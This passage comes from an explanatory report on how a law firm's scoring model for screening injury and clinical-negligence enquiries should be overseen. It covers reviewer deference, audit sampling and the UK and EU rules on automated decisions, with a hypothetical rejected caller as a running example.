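The agreement rate is the same in both rows, but in the second the firm loses 60 good cases without noticing. The second row also fits Noah Milton's figure of 91 per cent agreement. If the team overturned only 3 per cent, the visible rejection could be one reason for the difference. Another could be that Taylor and Milton were describing different versions of the tool. Taylor may also have meant 91 per cent by "overwhelming". Fletchers has not published the team's overturn rate.

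Prison officials in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to assess whether inmates will reoffend. Agudo and colleagues cite figures showing that officials disagree with it only 3.2 per cent of the time, although only 18 per cent of the inmates it rates as high-risk reoffend. These figures don't prove that the officials defer too much, because the first covers all ratings and the second only the high ones. The officials may mostly be agreeing with correct low ratings. Still, the 96.8 per cent agreement rate doesn't show how often high ratings turn out to be correct.

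Reviewers may also defer more to a machine than to a colleague. In *Putting a human in the loop*, people received predictions they knew were equally accurate, some from an algorithm and some from another person. They followed the algorithm's predictions more closely, although the other person's were almost always identical. Letting people adjust the predictions made them more willing to use the algorithm but reduced accuracy. An overturn team might therefore make a firm's lawyers and clients more comfortable with the score without improving the decisions.

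### Hiding the rejection from some reviewers

The firm can test whether seeing the model's rejection sways reviewers by randomly hiding it from some of them. Deleting the score from the screen isn't enough, because the overturn team knows that every file it gets is a rejection. The firm also has to mix in files that the model recommended continuing, and give both groups the same mixture. One group sees the score and the recommendation, and the other sees neither.

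Suppose each group reviews 400 rejected files. The group that can see the rejection overturns 12 (3 per cent), and the other group overturns 36 (9 per cent). The difference is 6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 3 to 9 points, so the firm can be fairly sure that seeing the rejection changes reviewers' decisions. With only 100 files in each group, the same percentages would give an interval from just below zero to about 12 points, and the firm couldn't rule out chance.

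The second group's overturn rate could be higher because it is keeping hopeless cases, so the firm should investigate the overturned files from both groups and count how many turn out to be good claims. If the overturn rates are equal, the reviewers probably aren't deferring to the score, but both groups may still be missing the same good claims because they read the same thin summary.

The main drawback is having to read files that the model marked to continue. If those make up a quarter of the mixture, the two groups together need to read about 270 of them. Reading them may also reveal hopeless cases that the model missed.

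### Auditing the rejected pile

A regular audit can measure how many wrongful rejections the other checks missed. A lawyer who had no part in the original decisions should re-read a random sample of finally rejected files without being told the original outcomes. As in the experiment, the sample should include some accepted files, so that she can't assume every case was rejected.

If she would have kept 12 cases in a sample of 200 rejections, the estimated error rate is 6 per cent. The usual approximate 95 per cent interval is

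0.06 ± 1.96 × √(0.06 × 0.94 / 200) = 0.06 ± 0.033

or roughly 3 to 9 per cent. The true rate could easily be half or one and a half times the estimate. At half an hour per file, the audit takes 100 hours.

That may be good enough for a first estimate, but it is a poor way to detect that a tool is getting worse. Suppose the normal error rate is 6 per cent, and the firm raises an alarm only when an audit finds so many errors that at least that many would occur by chance less than 5 per cent of the time.

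| Files in the audit | Errors needed for an alarm | Chance of an alarm if the rate rises to 9% | Chance of an alarm if the rate rises to 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7 | 16% | 39% |
| 200 | 19 | 44% | 89% |
| 800 | 60 | 94% | over 99% |

A firm that audits 50 files a quarter would probably miss even a doubling of wrongful rejections in any one quarter. Even if an audit of 50 files finds no errors, the true rate could still be almost 6 per cent. The firm could pool four quarters to get a sample of 200, but by then it may have been turning away callers with good claims for a year.

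The firm can find more errors in the same number of hours by sampling rejected files with higher scores more heavily, because more of the errors should be there. It then has to weight each file to correct for the uneven sampling when it calculates the overall error rate. It also needs to sample some files with the lowest scores, because the model may be confidently wrong about an unusual injury.

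### Test cases, time and practice

An audit shows how many good cases are missed, but the firm also needs to know how many of them a reviewer would catch. It can test this by planting files with known answers. A good test file would be an old enquiry that the firm rejected and another firm later won, with the identifying details removed. If reviewers catch 24 of 30 such files, their catch rate is 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 63 to 90 per cent.

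Planted files can also train reviewers by giving them quick feedback, which Li and Steyvers's participants had but real rejections don't provide. The firm can tell a lawyer within minutes that she rejected a good test case. The tests have to look like ordinary files, or reviewers will take extra care with them. The tests also tend to be unrepresentative, because the firm can only plant mistakes that it has already discovered.

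None of these checks works if reviewers have no time to disagree. Suppose a firm gets 2,000 enquiries a month and the model rejects 1,600. Reading each rejection for two minutes takes about 53 hours a month, while 15 minutes each takes 400 hours, or nearly three full-time jobs. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues, 2023), a study of ophthalmologists who used an AI system, identified a concern about anchoring and gathered views on three ways to reduce it. Its title refers to the same lack of time.

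A firm could limit how many files a reviewer handles in a day. If reviewers don't have time to read every rejected file carefully, they could give the full 15 minutes to those closest to the cut-off and to a random sample of the rest. That would leave many rejected callers without a meaningful second review, and the firm would have to say so. No trial appears to have established how many files a case screener can review before the checking becomes a formality.

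Reviewers can also lose the skill they need to check a tool's output. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* warns that clinicians who adopt an AI's recommendations uncritically may become less able to verify them independently. The Allegheny County staff who noticed wrong scores had learned their job before they had the tool, but a lawyer who joined Fletchers after 2021 may never have screened enquiries without a tool.

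The firm could maintain this skill by having each lawyer decide a small random share of enquiries every week without a score. This would take up some of the time the model saves, but it would also give the firm decisions that the score had not influenced, which it needs to check the model's calibration and to retrain it.

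## What the law and professional rules require of the human reviewer

A reviewer who has to get through 1,600 rejections in a month may approve most of them after a glance. Data protection law treats a person's decision differently from a machine's, so a firm needs to know whether a rejection approved this way counts as a person's decision or a machine's. Neither the UK nor the EU appears to have rules specifically for law firms that screen enquiries by score, so a firm has to work out its position from the general rules on automated decisions. Solicitors also have professional duties.

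### When a rejection counts as automated in the UK

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, with Articles 22A to 22D. These cover decisions that have a legal or "similarly significant" effect on a person and are made without meaningful human involvement. According to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions. Article 22 banned most of these decisions, but the new articles generally allow them if the organisation provides certain safeguards.

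Turning away a caller may not be a significant decision. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the data protection regulator, suggests considering factors including the effect on a person's finances, health and access to essential services. It doesn't mention legal services. A firm could argue that a rejected caller keeps all his legal rights and can ring another solicitor. But the ICO counts the automatic refusal of an online credit application as significant, although the applicant can try another lender. A claim for an injury that has stopped somebody working is probably at least as important to him as a loan. If a firm can't reliably tell which callers a rejection will seriously affect, the draft advises applying the safeguards to everyone.

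The rules also apply only if the system makes a decision rather than applying one that a person has already made. The ICO's example is a shop that decides in advance which payment cards to accept. By that reasoning, a program that rejects every case about an accident abroad, under a policy the partners chose, may fall outside the rules. A 30 per cent cut-off is different, even though a person chose the number, because the model evaluates each caller to produce the score.

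Human involvement must be "active and not just a token gesture". According to the ICO, the reviewer should understand the system's logic and limitations, consider the relevant facts, and have the authority to change the result. She should review every decision before the firm applies it. A lawyer who doesn't know whether 12 per cent is the chance of acceptance or the chance of success would struggle to meet the requirement to understand the system.

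Applied to case screening, the draft gives roughly these answers.

| How the firm handles low scores | Meaningful human involvement? |
|---|---|
| A lawyer considers each file and can keep it, before the caller hears anything | Yes |
| A lawyer approves a list of rejections without opening the files | No |
| A lawyer reads one file in ten and the rest go out automatically | Only for the files she reads |
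| The firm rejects automatically, and a lawyer looks if the caller complains | No |
| A member of staff types in the answers and the model decides | No |

A firm that reviews only the cases near the cut-off and a random sample of the others is therefore making automated decisions about everyone else. A firm that lets the model decide the clearest cases is also making automated decisions. Auditing a sample of the rejected cases may be an excellent way to find mistakes, but the decisions outside the sample are still automated.

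The Act also requires a firm to consider how far a decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) gives the example of a hospital that predicts patients' risk from their symptoms and history, then uses the prediction to decide which patients are most urgent. The prediction is profiling, and using it for triage without meaningful human involvement is automated decision-making. A score based on an injury and lost earnings looks similar to the hospital's prediction.

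Calling a tool a decision aid doesn't guarantee meaningful human involvement. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* describes the regulator's findings on recruitment, where many employers said their software only supported decisions, but in practice people often had no meaningful role.

In 2019 Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* summarised the ICO's view that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output. Fletchers' overturn team could therefore agree with SIDSS 97 per cent of the time and still pass this test, if it could show how its members assessed each file.

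### Health details bring a stricter rule

Clinical negligence firms benefit less from the 2025 reform than most businesses. Health information, such as the details of the bus driver's burst appendix or the joiner's wrist, is "special category" personal data. Article 22B still prohibits significant automated decisions based even partly on such data unless the organisation meets one of a few conditions. The ICO's *When can we use special category data in our ADM?* (2026) warns that a small amount of this data is enough for the prohibition to apply, including details that the system only infers.

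One condition is that the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, or that the law requires or authorises it. The firm must then show a substantial public interest as well. It would struggle to prove necessity, because the ICO asks whether a less intrusive method would work, and a lawyer could read the enquiry instead. Data protection law lets firms handle health data for legal claims, but Article 22B doesn't list that general permission.

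This leaves explicit consent as the realistic option. The caller has to agree in clear words, separately from any other consent, after the firm has explained the logic of the automated decision and its likely consequences. The caller must also be free to refuse, so the firm would presumably need a lawyer to consider the case of anyone who refused. Fletchers asks callers for consent before it puts their details through SIDSS. It has not published the wording, and it may not need this kind of consent if its lawyers really make every decision.

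If a decision is automated, Article 22C requires the firm to tell the caller about it and let him comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) says the explanation should cover the particular decision and the factors behind it, so a general privacy notice isn't enough. The reviewer must be able to change the result and should consider any new evidence. The firm normally has a month to respond.

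The chance to comment might have been the most useful of these for the joiner. If the firm had told him that his score was low because nothing showed the hospital had made a mistake, he might have asked the hospital for his X-ray report and found the radiologist's note.

As of early December 2026, the articles are binding, but the tests for meaningful involvement are the ICO's draft interpretation of them and could change. The ICO closed its consultation on the draft in May 2026, and its *AdTech 3.0*, dated 13 November 2026, still listed the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* adds that the regulator must write a statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account but which probably won't take effect before 2027.

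### When the score itself is the decision

In the EU, Article 22 of the original GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. It has exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent, and narrower ones for health data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording it, so a firm in the EU should check the current text.

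The leading case began when a lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it a poor score for her. She asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The agency told her the score and the general method but not how it had weighted her information, and argued that the lender had made the decision. A German court asked the EU's highest court, the CJEU, whether producing the score could itself be a decision.

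The CJEU held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the SCHUFA judgment, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's reasoning that if only the lender's final step counted as the decision, neither the lender nor the scoring company might have to answer for the automated part. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never objects.

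A software company that scored callers for several law firms in the EU could be in SCHUFA's position. A firm that runs its own tool is in a different position because it is already responsible for both the score and the rejection. But the judgment still makes it harder for such a firm to rely on a lawyer's signature if the lawyer almost always follows the score.

The judgment leaves open how to prove strong reliance. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU took its account of the lenders' behaviour from the German court, which said that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. This shows only how often the lenders' decisions agreed with a low score, so a firm would have better evidence if it had tested its reviewers with the score hidden.

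English courts don't have to follow the judgment, which came after Brexit and interpreted wording that the UK has since replaced. They may still find it persuasive when deciding whether a lawyer's involvement was meaningful.

### The AI Act names automation bias, but probably not for law firms

The EU's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, remain aware that they may over-rely on it, and disregard or reverse its output. People who are able to do these things may still not do them, which is Green's criticism of oversight rules in general.

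Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The rules for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). A system already on the market by the new date will generally be covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

A private firm's choice of cases doesn't appear to be on the list. The entry on justice covers systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case, and similar uses in alternative dispute resolution. A claimant's law firm is not a judicial authority. A public legal aid agency's scoring of applicants might come under the entry on eligibility for essential public assistance and services.

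Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* explains that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk, so an agency on the list couldn't avoid that classification by adding a reviewer. Under data protection law, by contrast, meaningful human involvement takes a decision outside the special rules on solely automated decisions.

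The Act doesn't apply to an English firm that uses its own tool for callers in England. Part of it applies in Northern Ireland, but Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* reports government guidance that the Act doesn't cover stand-alone software there.

### What solicitors' own regulator expects

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, published the warning notice *Misuse of AI* on 17 August 2026. It states that solicitors remain accountable for their work however they prepare it, and that they need appropriate human oversight. Firms must also have effective systems for managing the risks of AI. A solicitor who ignores the notice risks disciplinary action.

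The notice's two stated concerns are false information in court documents, especially invented cases, and breaches of client confidentiality. The Law Gazette reported that the regulator had received 42 reports of AI-related wrongdoing between July 2025 and July 2026, and that the issues under investigation were inaccurate citations, supervision and confidentiality. The notice doesn't discuss confidence scores or the choice of cases, but it defines AI broadly enough to include a random forest, and several of the rules it lists are relevant to screening.

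One rule requires solicitors to be able to justify their decisions, to show that they have met their professional obligations. This isn't a general duty to give every rejected caller reasons, but a bare percentage would be a weak answer to a complaint. Another rule forbids misleading clients, the court "or others", which would include somebody who never became a client. If a firm relies only on the model but writes that its lawyers have carefully considered the case, it may break this rule.

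The notice's advice on confidentiality could also affect training, because it says firms should make sure client data isn't used to train AI models "except where explicitly authorised and appropriate". The SRA is mainly worried about outside tools that keep what people type into them, but the wording isn't limited to those. A firm that has trained a model on tens of thousands of its own files should be able to say what authorised that use.

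In the United States, the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) covers generative AI, so it doesn't directly apply to a random forest. Under the opinion, lawyers should understand a tool's limitations and check its output as much as the task requires. It is more permissive about sampling than the ICO's draft. A lawyer who has tested a tool on some of the contracts in a set and found its summaries accurate needn't always read the rest herself. That seems reasonable for summaries of contracts, but each file in a rejected pile belongs to a different person, who doesn't benefit from an accurate decision about somebody else. The opinion isn't binding, because each state sets its own rules.

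### The joiner runs out of time

Suppose the joiner's enquiry scores 12 per cent and a lawyer approves the rejection in twenty seconds. The firm emails him that his claim is "unlikely to succeed". He believes it and contacts no other firm. Three and a half years after the emergency department sent him home, he gets his hospital records for another reason and finds the radiologist's note. A second solicitor tells him he had a good claim, but the three-year limit has passed.

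The joiner may still be able to claim more than three years after his injury. Under the Limitation Act 1980, the three years can start later, when the person first knew, or should have known, that he had a significant injury that the hospital might have caused. But the joiner's phone call to the firm, eight months after his hospital visit, is evidence that he already knew by then. A court can also allow a late claim if that would be fair. It considers, among other things, what legal advice the person sought and received, so the firm's discouraging email might help him.

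If the court refuses, he may want to sue the firm. The firm had no duty to take his case, and he probably had no contract with it. But since *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), English law has recognised that someone who takes responsibility for advice can owe a duty of care without a contract. In *Burgess v Lejonvarn* (2017), an architect had helped friends with a garden project without charging them. The Court of Appeal held that she didn't have to do any work for them, but had to take reasonable care over the work she did.

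Much therefore depends on what the firm told the joiner. If it said "We are unable to take your case", it expressed no opinion about the merits, but "Your claim is unlikely to succeed" sounds like legal advice, and he relied on it. Telling callers their chances of success within minutes, as Dan Taylor promises lawyers can do, carries the same risk, especially if the score predicts what the lawyers would decide rather than whether the claim would succeed.

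In an American case with very similar facts, *Togstad v. Vesely, Otto, Miller & Keefe* (1980), a woman consulted a lawyer about the treatment that had left her husband paralysed. The lawyer said he didn't think they had a case but would ask his partner, and she heard nothing more. She waited a year before consulting another lawyer, and the two-year limit for suing expired. The Minnesota Supreme Court upheld an award of about $650,000 against the firm. There was evidence that a careful lawyer would have looked at the hospital records and consulted an expert before giving an opinion, and would have told her about the time limit. An English court wouldn't have to follow this decision, and might expect less of a lawyer in a short phone call than in an office meeting.

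To prove his loss, the joiner would still have to show that he would probably have gone to another solicitor if the firm had worded its email differently. The court would then value the chance he lost. If the claim was worth £40,000 and had a 60 per cent chance of success, he might get about £24,000. He could also seek compensation under data protection law if the decision was really automated and he had not given explicit consent, though he would have to show that the breach caused his loss.

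With little extra effort, the firm could have told him in its email that it was declining the case on limited information, that another solicitor might disagree, and that he should get advice soon because claims usually have to start within three years. He had 28 months left, and the firm could also have given him a date to work to.

When a firm declines a case, the less it writes to the prospective client about the merits, the less likely it is to owe him a duty of care. But if the decision was automated, the firm has to explain the factors behind it. It can do this and still limit the risk of owing a duty of care if it describes the explanation as the reason for its decision and not as advice on his prospects.

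### Records of a real review

In its draft, the ICO asks organisations to record how a person was involved in a decision. In the joiner's case, a note of "Reviewed, agree with SIDSS" would prove little, especially if the system had logged the same lawyer closing 60 files in the previous half hour.

Suppose instead that the lawyer had noted her provisional view before she saw the score, then phoned the joiner and asked whether anybody had looked at his X-ray again. He didn't know. She explained how to request the report and recorded that she was declining the case because there was no evidence of a mistake, but would reconsider if the report showed one. The log also contained the score, the cut-off, the model version and a copy of the email giving the time limit.

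If the joiner never requested the report, he would lose the same claim. But a human would have made the decision, and he would find it much harder to show that the lawyer had been careless. A firm can satisfy the law with a genuine review that reaches the wrong answer, so even perfect records wouldn't show how many good claims it turns away.

Records about the reviewers also help, including their training, how many files they handle in a day, and how often each overrides the score. A lawyer who hasn't accepted a low-scoring case in two years may have had no reason to, but the firm should find out whether that is so before a court asks.

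The firm also has to decide how long to keep these records. Under data protection law, it must not hold personal information longer than it needs, and a rejected caller's medical history is an obvious candidate for early deletion. However, the joiner discovered the mistake almost three years after the firm rejected him. If the firm had deleted his file after one year, it could not have shown that anyone had read the file.
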